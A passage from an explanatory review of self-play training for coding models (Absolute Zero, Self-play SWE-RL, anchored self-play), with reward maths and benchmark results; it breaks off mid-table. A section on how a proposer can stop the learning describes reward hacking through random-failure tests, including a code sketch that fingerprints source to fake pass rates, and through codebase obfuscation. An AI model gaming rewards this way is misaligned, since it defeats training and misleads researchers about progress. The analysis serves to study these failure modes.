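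Variety tends to fall during training. Chae and colleagues found that the model's outputs became more predictable in both roles, though less so when it was setting exercises. Reinforcement learning naturally has this effect because it makes successful outputs more likely at the expense of others. Theorem provers that train on exercises they set themselves also reach plateaus. The next section describes strategies a proposer can use to earn its reward while defeating the purpose of training.

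Zhao and colleagues gave Absolute Zero the identity function, f(x) = x, as its starting example. Liu and colleagues write that the system's proposer tends to generate trivial problems like this one, which overstates what Zhao and colleagues reported. Zhao and colleagues did find a similar failure in a version they abandoned, which asked the proposer to build new programs out of earlier ones. The model often wrote a program f that returned the result of the earlier program g unchanged, so f(g(x)) = g(x) and the exercise was no harder than before. In the version they kept, the programs became more complex and varied during training. Chae and colleagues likewise found that later deduction exercises were harder than earlier ones.

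### Learnable information

Liu and colleagues offer a more general explanation for why these loops stall. They argue that a loop can keep producing new exercises without producing anything new to learn, and they propose a way to measure the difference.

Their starting point is the idea that learning is a form of compression. Suppose someone wants to send a dataset X as briefly as possible by first describing a model P and then encoding the data with it. Better predictions make for a shorter code. The total length is

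|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the model's description and the second term is the average length of the encoded data. Now restrict the choice to models with at most C parameters and an amount T of computing per prediction, and let P\* be the one with the smallest total. Then

S(X) = |P\*| and H(X) = E[log 1/P\*(X)].

S is the structure that the learner has to absorb to predict the data well. Liu and colleagues treat S as the learnable information and call it "epiplexity", a term from earlier work by Finzi and colleagues. H is what still looks random to that learner. A page of one repeated letter and a page of random digits both have low S, but H is low for the repeated letter and high for the digits. A useful exercise has high S. Which exercises qualify depends on C and T, because a pattern that a large model can learn may look like noise to a small one.

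Nobody can find P\* for a language model directly, so the researchers estimate S from the training run. They add up how much worse the model predicted each token when it first saw it than it does after training:

S ≈ Σ [log 1/P_before(z) − log 1/P_after(z)].

Imagine three small datasets of four items each, with losses in bits:

| Dataset | Losses on first reading | Loss per item after training | Estimated S |
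|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Structured | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 2 | 12 |

The model learned only from the third dataset. A dataset's solve rate doesn't always show whether a model can learn from it, because a solver that guesses coin tosses succeeds half the time and learns nothing.

In a first coding experiment, Liu and colleagues had three models write exercises in Absolute Zero's format, then measured S by training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on those exercises. Exercises from stronger proposers contained more learnable information, and induction exercises contained much more than deduction or abduction exercises. S rose and then fell as the solver got larger. Liu and colleagues think that the largest models memorised the exercises instead of learning the patterns. Another possibility is that these models already knew more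 of the patterns, leaving them less to learn.

The second experiment followed a 3-billion-weight model through nine rounds of Absolute Zero's training. The table shows S in thousands of bits.

| Round | Induction | Abduction | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 48.8 | 146.2 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 49.4 | 156.3 |
| 3 | 458.9 | 49.2 | 148.9 |
| 4 | 459.6 | 162.5 | 157.4 |
| 5 | 76.5 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| 6 | 76.7 | 177.6 | 45.2 |
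| 7 | 462.1 | 181.3 | 151.7 |
| 8 | 77.2 | 183.3 | 151.8 |
| 9 | 474.3 | 49.2 | 160.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that learnable information fluctuates dramatically instead of growing steadily, but the fluctuations may come from how S is measured. The values in each column jump between two levels, such as roughly 76 and 460 for induction, with nothing in between. The procedure trains for several passes over the data and reports S from whichever pass gives the shortest total description. A tiny change in the data could move the choice from one pass to the next and make S jump, even if the exercises had hardly changed. The table therefore doesn't establish that the exercises fluctuated, or that they stopped containing anything to learn.

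Liu and colleagues say that rewards in the same run rose for all three kinds of task, but in abduction the proposer's reward fell from −0.15 to −0.46, while the solver's rose from 0.15 to 0.94. Under Absolute Zero's scoring rules, a solver reward of 0.94 means that at least 96% of the answers were correct. The abduction exercises had become too easy for the solver, which the proposer's reward is meant to prevent. Shortcuts like `[11]` may be part of the cause, though the experiment didn't test for them.

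Liu and colleagues recommend three remedies. The proposer and the verifier should improve along with the solver, the model should gain parameters or thinking time as the exercises get richer, and the system should look for outside material that suits its current ability. Their experiments don't test whether these changes would keep a loop improving.

### Can a closed loop learn about the world?

The third remedy reflects a general argument that a model can't learn about the world from its own output. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, state it precisely. Let X be the facts that matter for a task, Z_t the model after t rounds and D_t the data it generates. If the next model learns only from those data, we have a chain

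X → Z_t → D_t → Z_{t+1}.

Mutual information, written I(X; Z), measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, says that no step in such a chain can increase it:

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t).

If a model is unsure whether a country's payroll tax is 20% or 22%, it can write and solve a thousand payroll exercises without learning the rate, because running the programs in Python only confirms what they return.

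The conclusion changes if the loop includes an outside signal S, such as a verifier. (This S has nothing to do with learnable information.) The limit then becomes

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t),

where the last term is what the signal can tell the model that it doesn't already know. Absolute Zero has such a signal in the Python interpreter. A model that thinks `-7 // 2` gives −3 will discover that Python returns −4. So the loop is open to facts about Python and closed to facts about tax, users or existing software. This is the limitation that Wei and colleagues illustrated with a person who has only an interpreter.

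Li and colleagues also saw a training loop deteriorate without an outside signal. They had a model judge chatbot answers without fixed criteria, and repeatedly trained it on its own earlier judgments. The answers stayed the same, but the model became stricter every round, until it rejected nearly all of them.

However, mutual information doesn't account for computation. AlphaZero had the complete rules of chess from the start, and the rules determine perfect play. By this measure, it had nothing left to learn, yet self-play took it from random moves to superhuman strength. The inequality still holds, but it doesn't measure how well a system can use the information it has.

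Liu and colleagues use this point to explain how self-play can make progress. Many calculations are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easy, but finding the two factors from 8,051 takes more work. A proposer that chooses the answer first can therefore set a problem it could not solve. Abduction has this form, because running a program forwards is usually easier than finding an input that gives a particular output. AlphaTensor's practice problems were also made by choosing the answer first.

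The mathematical version concerns a one-way permutation, a function f that rearranges strings of length n and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Y = f(X) for a random string X, then X and Y contain exactly the same information in the usual sense. For a learner with limited computing, Finzi and colleagues' theorem says that

H_poly(X | Y) − H_poly(Y | X) ≥ c log n,

where H_poly is the uncertainty that remains for such a learner and c is a positive constant. X is harder to predict from Y than Y is from X, even though each determines the other.

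This doesn't prove that training will close the gap. No feasible learner can reverse a true one-way function, so practicing on one would be useless. Self-play needs problems that are hard enough for the solver to fail sometimes but have a pattern it can learn.

### Starting from random weights

The best evidence that computation can produce useful structure comes from *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), in which Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues start two networks from random weights instead of using a pretrained model. A generator writes programs in a very simple language that can express any computation. Each program outputs a sequence of bytes, and a learner is trained to predict the next byte. Every string of instructions is a valid program, so even a random generator produces something to learn from.

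The researchers first thought of rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict. But a program can make a sequence as hard as it likes by adding random bytes, which teach nothing. They chose a reward based on the learner's recent progress instead. If θ_e is the learner's weights at round e, and θ_{e/2} its weights half as many rounds in, the reward for a sequence y is

r = |⟨∇L(y; θ_e), P_e ⊙ (θ_{e/2} − θ_e)⟩|.

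The first part, ∇L, is the gradient of the learner's loss on y, and P_e adjusts for the optimiser's step size for each weight. The reward is high when learning from y would change the weights along the same line as the learner's recent training. It is low for random bytes, which push the weights in unrelated directions, and for sequences the learner has mastered, which hardly change the weights.

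Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on natural data it had never trained on, including English text, images, speech, melodies and DNA. Its loss fell predictably as they spent more computing C on self-play, following

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

E is the level that the loss approaches, and α sets how fast it gets there. If α were 0.1, ten times as much compute would remove about a fifth of the remaining gap between the loss and E. The researchers report exponents comparable to those from training directly on natural data. Training on sequences from a fixed random mixture of programs in the same language led to much slower improvement.

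This is a far stronger version of "zero data" than Absolute Zero's, because no natural data entered the training itself. The researchers still influenced the result by using the loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, and by picking the reward after trying several in small experiments. The learner probably acquired general skills, such as detecting repetition and nested patterns, that help with almost any kind of sequence.

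The adaptive generator also seems to help much more here than the trained proposer does in Absolute Zero, probably because Absolute Zero's base model already writes sensible programs when asked. Most random programs in a minimal language do nothing interesting, so learning which ones to write helps more there.

The fitted curve has a floor at E, so it predicts diminishing returns rather than endless progress. Cowsik and colleagues aim to teach only general structure, which they distinguish from what they call contingent information, the particular facts and symbols of a dataset. A learner trained this way could become good at spotting repeated words, but it would have to see some English to learn how "Wednesday" is spelled.

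## Self-play SWE-RL, a model that breaks and repairs real repositories

Wei and colleagues released Self-play SWE-RL in December 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. A single language model alternates between breaking a working repository, as the proposer, and trying to repair it, as the solver. It practises on software that people have written, whereas Absolute Zero's model practises on short programs that it writes itself.

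The system's only input is a collection of Docker images, each containing a copy of a project and everything it needs to run. Nobody gives the model bug reports or tells it which tests the project has or how to run them. It has to find the tests itself, using a command line and an editor.

### Making a bug

Suppose one image contains a small statistics library. Its `median` function sorts a list and returns the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if the list's length is even. In another file, `summarise` drops missing values before reporting results. The project's developers wrote tests for both functions.

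The proposer's instructions ask for one of two kinds of damage. It can delete substantial pieces of code, or it can look through the project's history for past fixes and undo them. In either case, the project must still run. Here the proposer deletes the part of `median` that handles even-length lists and the lines of `summarise` that drop missing values. It then submits five files:

- `test_files.txt` lists the test files that will judge a repair.
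- `test_script.sh` runs those tests.
- `test_parser.py` converts the output into a list of which tests passed and which failed.
- `bug_inject.diff` records the changes that break the code.
- `test_weaken.diff` records changes to the tests that hide the bug.

The last file changes one of the developers' tests, which checks `median` on several lists. The test now fails because `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` no longer returns 2.5, so the proposer deletes the line that checks this. The remaining lines all use lists of odd length, so the test passes again although the function is still broken. Many real bugs also survive because the existing tests miss them. The deleted line precisely states something the program should do and doesn't, so the system can later use it as the specification for the repair.

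Before the solver sees the bug, the system runs a series of checks:

1. The listed test files must all exist in the original repository, and they must include every file that the weakening patch changes.
2. The script and parser must work, and enough tests must pass on the original code.
3. The bug must change at least a minimum number of code files and cause at least a minimum number of passing tests to fail.
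4. Some of those failing tests must pass again once the proposer has weakened them.
5. Every changed code file must contribute to the bug.

For the fifth check, the system starts from the complete bug, restores one file at a time and reruns the original tests. Restoring the file with `median` makes the even-length test pass, and restoring the file with `summarise` makes the missing-values test pass, so both files contribute to the bug. If the proposer had also edited a comment in a third file, restoring that file would not fix any test, and the system would reject the whole submission. The rule also excludes some genuine bugs, because if every failing test needs both files to be correct, restoring only one of them fixes no test.

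Because of the first check, a repair is judged by tests that the project's developers wrote. The model chooses among them and writes the script that runs them, but it doesn't have to invent a standard of correctness. "No human-labelled data" therefore means that nobody prepared tasks for the training, although people produced the code, its tests and its history.

### Repairing it, and reusing a failed repair

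The system applies both patches to a fresh copy of the project. It also deletes the project's version history so the solver can't look up the original code there. The solver then receives a standard message containing the weakening patch in reverse, which adds the deleted test lines back, and a request to make the code pass the tests. It gets no description of the problem in ordinary language.

Suppose the solver restores `summarise` correctly, but its `median` computes the average of the two middle values as `(a + b) // 2`. In Python, `//` rounds down, so `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` returns 2 instead of 2.5. When the solver submits its patch, the system puts the original test files back, in case the solver edited them, and runs the script. The even-length test fails, so the whole attempt fails.

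The failed repair can now become a new task, which Wei and colleagues call a higher-order bug. The next solver starts from the version with `//` and has to find out why the result is wrong. Programmers often make mistakes like this, but they rarely leave out half a function. A failed repair makes the solver edit code that almost works, whereas deleted code mainly teaches it to reconstruct what is missing. The researchers reuse only first attempts because they expect bugs from later rounds to overlap with existing ones.

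The solver sees all the tests used to judge it, which is one weakness of this set-up. A program that returned 2.5 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and a wrong answer for every other even-length list could earn full reward. Wei and colleagues did not observe such behaviour, but they suggest keeping some tests private in future versions.

### The two rewards

The solver earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. It makes eight attempts at each bug, and s is the fraction that succeed. The proposer's reward is

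- −1 if the bug fails the consistency checks,
- −α if s = 0 or s = 1,
- 1 − (1 + α)s if 0 < s < 1.

The constant α is 0.8, so a valid bug still earns slightly more than an invalid one even if the solver learns nothing from it. A bug that the solver fixes in two of eight attempts earns 1 − 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.55.

As with Absolute Zero's reward, chance makes it unwise for the proposer to aim for bugs that the solver almost never fixes. If the solver has probability p of fixing a bug on each attempt, the average of s is p, so the expression 1 − 1.8s averages 1 − 1.8p. It already gives the right value of −0.8 at s = 1, but at s = 0 it gives 1 where the true reward is −0.8. We therefore have to subtract 1.8 whenever all eight attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁸. The expected reward for a valid bug is

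R(p) = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸.

| Chance of a fix per attempt, p | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | −0.28 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 0.05 |
| 0.26 | 9% | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | about 0 | −0.35 |

To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

−1.8 + 14.4(1 − p)⁷ = 0, so (1 − p)⁷ = 1/8 and p ≈ 0.26.

Wei and colleagues put the peak at "around 0.2", slightly below the exact value. For valid bugs, the reward is 1.8 times Absolute Zero's reward, minus 0.8, so both rewards peak in the same place.

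The position of the peak depends on G, the number of attempts per bug, but not on α. The peak is at p = 1 − G^(−1/(G−1)), which gives 0.37 for four attempts, 0.26 for eight and 0.06 for 64. More attempts make it easier to tell a very hard bug from an impossible one, so the proposer can safely aim for harder bugs. The difficulty it prefers therefore depends partly on how many attempts the researchers had the compute to run.

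The solver's average reward on a bug is s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1. Adding the proposer's reward gives

(1 − 1.8s) + (2s − 1) = 0.2s

for every s above zero. The two rewards almost cancel, so the game is nearly zero-sum as long as the solver succeeds at least once. If it never succeeds, the proposer gets −0.8 and the solver −1, and both lose. This exception is what discourages the proposer from setting impossible tasks.

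### What 150 steps achieved

The base model was a version of Meta's 32-billion-weight Code World Model from before Meta's own reinforcement learning. Each training run used 512 H100 GPUs, of which 448 generated attempts and 64 updated the network. Training lasted 150 steps and covered roughly 2.5 billion tokens.

Wei and colleagues tested the model on two collections of real issues, giving it one attempt at each issue. SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues from open-source projects, which people have checked for clarity and fair tests. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 issues that are meant to resemble complex commercial work. Self-play raised the score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, or about 52 more issues solved, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 57 more.

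These gains are too large to be noise. The researchers report a typical standard error of about two points for comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, and the improvement there is about five times that.

They also trained a baseline on human data, using the same base model, images and training settings. It received issue descriptions that people had written or edited, along with the matching tests and the commands to run them. The self-play model scored higher than this baseline on both benchmarks throughout training. This is surprising because the benchmarks describe their issues in ordinary language, which only the baseline had practised on. The self-play model must have learned something about repairing code that still applied when the problem was stated differently.

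The lead over the baseline is weaker evidence than the improvement over the base model. With an error of two points, a lead of two or three points at a single checkpoint would mean little, and successive checkpoints of one run are not independent tests. The baseline also had only the tasks people had prepared for those images, while the proposer could keep making new ones from the same code. Self-play is supposed to have this advantage, but the experiment doesn't show how it would compare with a much larger collection of tasks, such as the one Reflection AI built for Beam.

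### Which parts of the system mattered

To find out where the improvement came from, Wei and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested each version on all 1,231 issues.

Training the model only to inject bugs made it worse at fixing issues. Training it only to repair bugs, using a fixed set from earlier self-play runs, helped less than full self-play. The researchers conclude that the model needs a supply of bugs that changes as it learns. That is plausible, but the repair-only version also had a limited number of bugs and didn't practise finding tests and working out how to break a project, which may help with repair.

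How much the solver improved also depended on the type of bug. When told only to introduce bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing `var = 0` with `var = 1`, and the solver improved least. Telling it to delete substantial code worked better, and mixing deletions with reversals of past changes worked best. Much of the curriculum's quality therefore came from instructions written by people and from bugs that developers had already fixed.

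One test gave the proposer +1 for any bug that passed the consistency checks and −1 for any other, regardless of how the solver did. This version performed almost as well as the full system. Rewarding the proposer for bugs of the right difficulty, which was meant to replace the equally strong opponent in Go, therefore made hardly any difference.

Wei and colleagues suspect that the solve rate is too noisy to learn from, and the formula supports this. At p = 0.26, where the expected reward peaks, the reward for a single bug has a standard deviation of about 0.44, but the expected reward is only 0.28 higher than at p = 0.5. One result is therefore weak evidence of which of two bugs was closer to the ideal difficulty, and no evidence of why. They add that bugs of the wrong difficulty waste computing but don't harm the solver. The proposer changes even without feedback about difficulty, because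 it shares its weights with a solver that is still learning.

This agrees with the results from Absolute Zero, where training the proposer added little in coding. It also fits an experiment in *Survive or Collapse*, where Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the reward from the checks on what enters training. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model to predict the output of Python programs that it wrote itself. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The researchers also varied whether the solver was rewarded for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its own other attempts, and whether the proposer's reward used Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

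| Who earned rewards based on Python's output | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer and solver | 71% | 0.2% |
| Proposer only | 67% | 0.2% |
| Neither | 67% | 0.7% |

The model's accuracy before training was about 14%. Every reward worked, but only with the filter. Even a solver with correct rewards failed without it, because the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays a number. In a toy language where every valid program has exactly one output, solvers with correct rewards did not collapse without the filter, which suggests that the filter matters because ordinary programs can be ambiguous.

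Accuracy also collapsed when the filter let through too many faulty programs. In runs where neither role's reward used Python's output, accuracy was about 65% when the filter let through 20% of the faulty programs, but only 0.4% when it let through 40%. Pu and colleagues used one small model and much simpler tasks than repairing a repository, so these thresholds won't apply directly to Self-play SWE-RL. But its consistency checks do the same job as the filter, and may matter more to its success than its carefully designed reward.

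A more informative reward might help more. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared several proposer rewards in its own system for making and repairing bugs. After three rounds of training, a reward for difficulty alone gave 47.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and one that favoured solve rates near one half gave 48.8%. A gradient-based reward like the one in *CompassPlay*, with 100 trusted outside tasks as the reference, gave 50.4%.

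### Whether the gains continue

Wei and colleagues describe steady improvement over the whole run, but 150 steps are too few to rule out a later plateau. Absolute Zero's smallest model stopped improving on its practice tasks after about 200 steps, which a curve ending at step 150 would not have shown. (A step of Self-play SWE-RL involves far more text, so the step counts aren't directly comparable.) The run shows that the model could improve considerably without prepared tasks, but it gives no reliable estimate of how far that improvement would go.

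The researchers report that they could not train for longer or scale the system up because training became unstable and the model began to produce gibberish. They don't know the cause, but they list the training settings, the length of the attempts, the base model's earlier training and self-play itself as possibilities. Instability differs from a plateau because better engineering might remove it without any change to the tasks. Until someone does that, nobody can observe what happens later in a run of this size.

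Two other groups have run the method on smaller models for several rounds. Xiao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for five rounds, with 12,000 validated bugs in each of the first three. They compared the method with their own system, which summarises the solver's past mistakes and uses the summaries to choose new bugs.

| Round | Self-play SWE-RL, SWE-bench Verified | Socratic-SWE, SWE-bench Verified |
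|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| 1 | 44.2% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 45.8% | 48.4% |
| 3 | 47.0% | 50.4% |
| 4 | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| 5 | 48.0% | 52.0% |

Both curves had nearly flattened by the fifth round, when Self-play SWE-RL gained 0.2 points, or one issue out of 500. Xiao and colleagues blame the fixed pool of repositories, from which they think the model had less and less to learn. They didn't test this by adding repositories, and a 9-billion-weight model may also have been near its own limit. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, who had more reason to tune their own system. Even so, the steadily shrinking gains are the most direct evidence of a plateau in this kind of self-play.

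Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, found a smaller effect. Their version of Self-play SWE-RL raised a 30-billion-weight Qwen model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 27.7% to 29.1% over three rounds, but repeated evaluations of the same model varied by about as much. The training was also very small in scale, starting from 101 resolved issues. Related systems in the same study used about 100 million tokens in total, compared with 2.5 billion in Wei and colleagues' run, so the result is weak evidence of what the method can do at scale.

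Their diagnosis of the generated bugs is more useful. The solver attempted each of 63 bugs four times. It failed every attempt on 47 and succeeded every time on three, leaving 13 with mixed results. Only mixed results provide a training signal, so the other 79% of the bugs provided none. Generating more bugs wouldn't solve this if most were still too hard.

Liang and colleagues worked around the problem by adding a second model as a teacher. The teacher fixed 17 of the 47 bugs at least once in four attempts, and the solver could learn from the better-supported repairs. With this help, the solver reached 31.7% in the same number of rounds. When training continued until progress on a separate set of issues stopped, the solver reached 32.0% with 101 starting issues, 32.6% with 400 and 33.3% with 1,000. These differences are small compared with the noise, but they fit the idea that the supply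 of outside material affects the level at which progress stops.

### How a proposer can stop the learning

Wei and colleagues analyse the game in theory because the experiments can't show what would happen if the proposer became very good at it. They conclude that a sufficiently capable proposer can earn its maximum reward while the solver learns nothing useful, which counts against unlimited self-play.

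The proposer's expected reward is highest when the solver succeeds with probability p\*, which is about 0.26 under the reward above. Other sensible rewards also have an optimal probability, which for s^a(1 − s)^b is close to a/(a + b) when there are many attempts. Because the reward depends only on how often the solver succeeds, the easiest way for the proposer to reach the optimal rate may be to make the result independent of what the solver does.

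#### Random failure

If the proposer can write tests, it can write one that passes at random with probability 0.26, so about a quarter of the solver's attempts succeed whatever the solver does. The proposer earns its best expected reward of 0.37, and the solver averages 2 × 0.26 − 1 = −0.48. More than 90% of such bugs produce a mixture of successes and failures, which looks ideal for training, but training then reinforces whatever the lucky attempts happened to do.

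An obvious defence is to require that a test always give the same result on the same code. But the proposer can use the code itself to generate a number that only looks random:

```python
def test_total():
    code = read_source_files()
    if fingerprint(code) == ORIGINAL:
        return
    assert pseudo_random(seed=fingerprint(code)) < 0.26
```

Here `fingerprint` turns the code into a number that changes unpredictably with any edit. The same repair now always gets the same result, but eight different repairs get eight unrelated results. Requiring the original code to pass doesn't help either, because the test checks for the original and passes it.

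Self-play SWE-RL blocks the simplest version of this by restoring the developers' test files. But the proposer still writes the script that runs the tests and the parser that reports their results, so in principle it could hide the same trick in either one.

#### Obfuscation

Even if the proposer can't touch anything connected with the tests, it can put the random failure into the program and then rewrite the entire codebase so that nobody can understand it. The solver then can't find the line to remove. It could make the program fail every time, but that would hurt both players, so its best response is to do nothing.

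Wei and colleagues think this is hard to rule out in theory for any proposer that can write arbitrary programs. A rule against one form of obfuscation leaves countless others. They say that in practice a proposer might never discover the strategy, however intelligent it is, if it doesn't understand its situation.

#### Tunnel vision

A proposer with much less freedom can still stay within one narrow kind of task and adjust its difficulty. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication. When the solver improves, the proposer adds digits until the solve rate returns to the target.

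Suppose a calculation has n steps and the solver gets each step right with probability 0.99. It completes the whole calculation with probability 0.99^n, or about 0.26 for n = 135. If practice raises the accuracy per step to 0.999, the proposer needs about 1,350 steps to bring the solve rate back to 0.26. The exercises seem harder because they are ten times as long, but the solver has learned only multiplication, and it will eventually stop improving even at that.

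Joining unrelated tasks is likewise an easy way for the proposer to raise the difficulty without finding anything new to teach. If the solver has a 70% chance of fixing each of four ordinary bugs, it fixes all four with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24. In a repository, the proposer could also hide one familiar type of bug a little better each time.

Tunnel vision is the more realistic danger, because the proposer needs no special insight to fall into it. R-Zero, the system that trains on majority answers, shows signs of it. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero's questions can look varied while relying on the same few underlying patterns. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that R-Zero's proposer stagnates early and that standard diversity measures miss this. However, these problems may be less severe in a system that runs tests.

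Nobody has reported a proposer using random failure or obfuscation in Self-play SWE-RL. The reward experiment suggests that the proposer may have learned too little from the solve rate in 150 steps to exploit it. A better proposer or a much longer run would make the reward more effective, but would also make the bad strategies easier to find. Removing the solve rate from the reward would remove the incentive to control it, and appears to do little harm in a short run. But a proposer rewarded for any valid bug could settle on whichever kind passes the checks most easily.

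### Why the researchers want less self-play

In a two-player zero-sum game, more self-play is desirable in principle because a player that reaches equilibrium cannot lose on average to anyone. When one player finds a trick, the other has a reason to learn the counter, and knowing that counter is part of playing the game well. In coding, the proposer's best tricks have no counter that would make the solver a better programmer, so its tasks may become less useful as it explores the rules more thoroughly.

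Making the coding game fully zero-sum does not solve the problem, because the proposer would then do best by setting impossible tasks. Xiao and colleagues tried a zero-sum version by adapting SPIRAL, a method that trains language models on competitive games, so that one agent injected bugs and the other repaired them. The 9-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6% to 44.4% on SWE-bench Verified in two rounds and then slipped to 44.0%, while Self-play SWE-RL reached 47.0%. The two methods differed in more than the reward, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward alone.

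Wei and colleagues therefore recommend a "shallower" proposer, which uses what the model already knows about software without fully optimising its reward. It can learn to pass the consistency checks and roughly judge difficulty, but it should stay close to its original instructions and stop well before it develops tunnel vision. It should also base its tasks on a large and varied set of real code or documents.

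One of their experiments supports the second recommendation. They trained a model on only the 23 repositories that the two benchmarks draw from, using versions that predate all the test issues. The model did no better than one trained on a larger number of other repositories, probably because 23 projects offer too little variety.

The researchers are even more cautious about language. They tried to have the proposer write issue descriptions as users would, but the descriptions copied the tests, made little sense and became nearly identical. Better models might write better descriptions, but the researchers also object in principle, because two copies of a model that only have to communicate with each other could stop using language as people do and develop a more efficient code.

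The same applies to cooperation more generally. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Purely selfish players would learn to accept any positive offer. Real people often reject unfair ones, so a system that had only played against itself would misjudge them. Much of programming involves finding out what someone wants, and practice against a copy of itself doesn't teach a system to do that.

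Under these recommendations, "unbounded" progress in coding would still be limited by human work. AlphaZero needed only a few pages of rules to generate as much useful practice as its computers allowed. Self-play SWE-RL can make many bugs from each repository, but its creators expect it to need a broad supply of repositories and a limit on how far the proposer develops. People have written far more code than carefully checked programming tasks, so this limit may be much more distant than the one on ordinary training.

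Real code doesn't guarantee realistic bugs, either. The consistency checks establish that a bug breaks something, but not that a programmer would make it. *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya et al.) points out that unit tests check whether code is correct, not whether a bug is realistic, so a proposer can pass every check while its bugs become less and less like the ones people need fixed.

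## Anchored self-play and the problem of unrealistic bugs

Every game of Go has the same rules, so a Go program always practises the game it will later play. No fixed rules define the tasks in software, which change whenever someone starts a project, releases a library or wants something new from an old program. A proposer of coding tasks therefore has to predict which ones are worth practising, and the tests are little use for this.

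The `median` function from earlier should return 2.5 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. A programmer might forget that a list of even length has two middle values. A proposer might instead add a line that returns the first element whenever the list has exactly four elements. Both programs fail the same test and might be equally hard for a solver to fix, but people make only the first kind of mistake.

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in terms of probability distributions. Let P_s(b | x) be the distribution of bugs b that a source s, such as human programmers, produces for a task x. The solver should do well on bugs from P_s, but self-play trains it on bugs from the proposer's distribution, π_G(b | x). A bug only has to fail at least one test, and a vast number of programs do. The rewards don't encourage π_G to match P_s, so the two distributions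 can diverge.

### Planted bugs and accidental bugs

Drift makes worse a problem that artificial bugs already had. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports that detectors trained on such bugs scored above 90% on test sets of the same kind. When they scanned real repositories, fewer than 10% of their warnings were correct. Unrealistic bugs may not explain the whole gap, because real bugs are also rare. If one place in 100 contains a bug, and a detector is right 90% of the time on both faulty and correct code, the share of its warnings that are correct is only

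0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%.

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of creating bugs in real repositories. They either told an AI agent to plant a bug, or told it to add a feature and kept the result if it accidentally broke existing tests. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 49.9% on SWE-bench Verified on 1,200 more worked solutions. Solutions to planted bugs left the score unchanged, while solutions to accidental bugs raised it to 51.9%.

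This is suggestive, but the same training on accidental bugs slightly lowered the score of a 14-billion-parameter model. The planted bugs were also at a disadvantage in the comparison, because most of them involved stored state or shared copies of data, the kinds of fault that the agent's instructions had recommended. The accidental bugs were not fully realistic either, since they changed 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for the real issues in SWE-bench Verified.

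### A benchmark that varies only the bug

To measure drift, Choi and colleagues built BugSourceBench. Its main test set has 127 Python tasks, each with instructions, unit tests and four broken programs:

- **Human:** annotators made one to four small changes to a correct solution.
- **Human-edited:** a language model wrote a wrong solution, and annotators edited it but left it wrong.
- **Qwen-7B:** a 7-billion-parameter model tried to solve the task and failed.
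- **GPT-OSS-20B:** a stronger model tried and failed.

The task and tests stay the same, so any difference in fix rate must come from the bug. One task is to add up each row of a table, run a statistical analysis on the sums and plot a share of the variance. The annotators' bug changed the settings of the analysis, and the human-edited program plotted the variance instead of the share. Both models got the direction of the addition wrong.

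Annotators created the benchmark's "human" bugs on purpose, with instructions to imitate common mistakes. Its only unplanned errors come from the two language models.

### How ordinary self-play drifted

Choi and colleagues trained one model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, to create and fix bugs in 900 training tasks. As the proposer, the model turns a correct solution into four candidate bugs. As the solver, it tries to fix each valid bug four times. The proposer receives a reward of −1 for an invalid bug, 1 for a valid bug that the solver fixes in one to three of the four attempts, and −0.2 for a valid bug that the solver fixes every time or never.

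With four attempts, every mixture of successes and failures falls in the rewarded range. If the solver has probability q of fixing a bug on each attempt, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − q⁴ − (1 − q)⁴.

This is highest, at 87.5%, when q = 1/2, so the proposer does best with bugs that the solver fixes half the time, however strange they are.

In self-play, later versions of the proposer made bugs that were harder for a fixed solver, and later versions of the solver fixed more bugs from a fixed proposer. But on BugSourceBench the fix rate rose early in training and then fell, which the self-play results alone would not have shown. The drop was largest on the two kinds of bug that people helped create.

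The decline appears in the training curves but not in the final comparison, because the researchers used 81 separate tasks to choose which checkpoint of each model to test. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed in one attempt.

| Method | Human | Human-edited | Qwen-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
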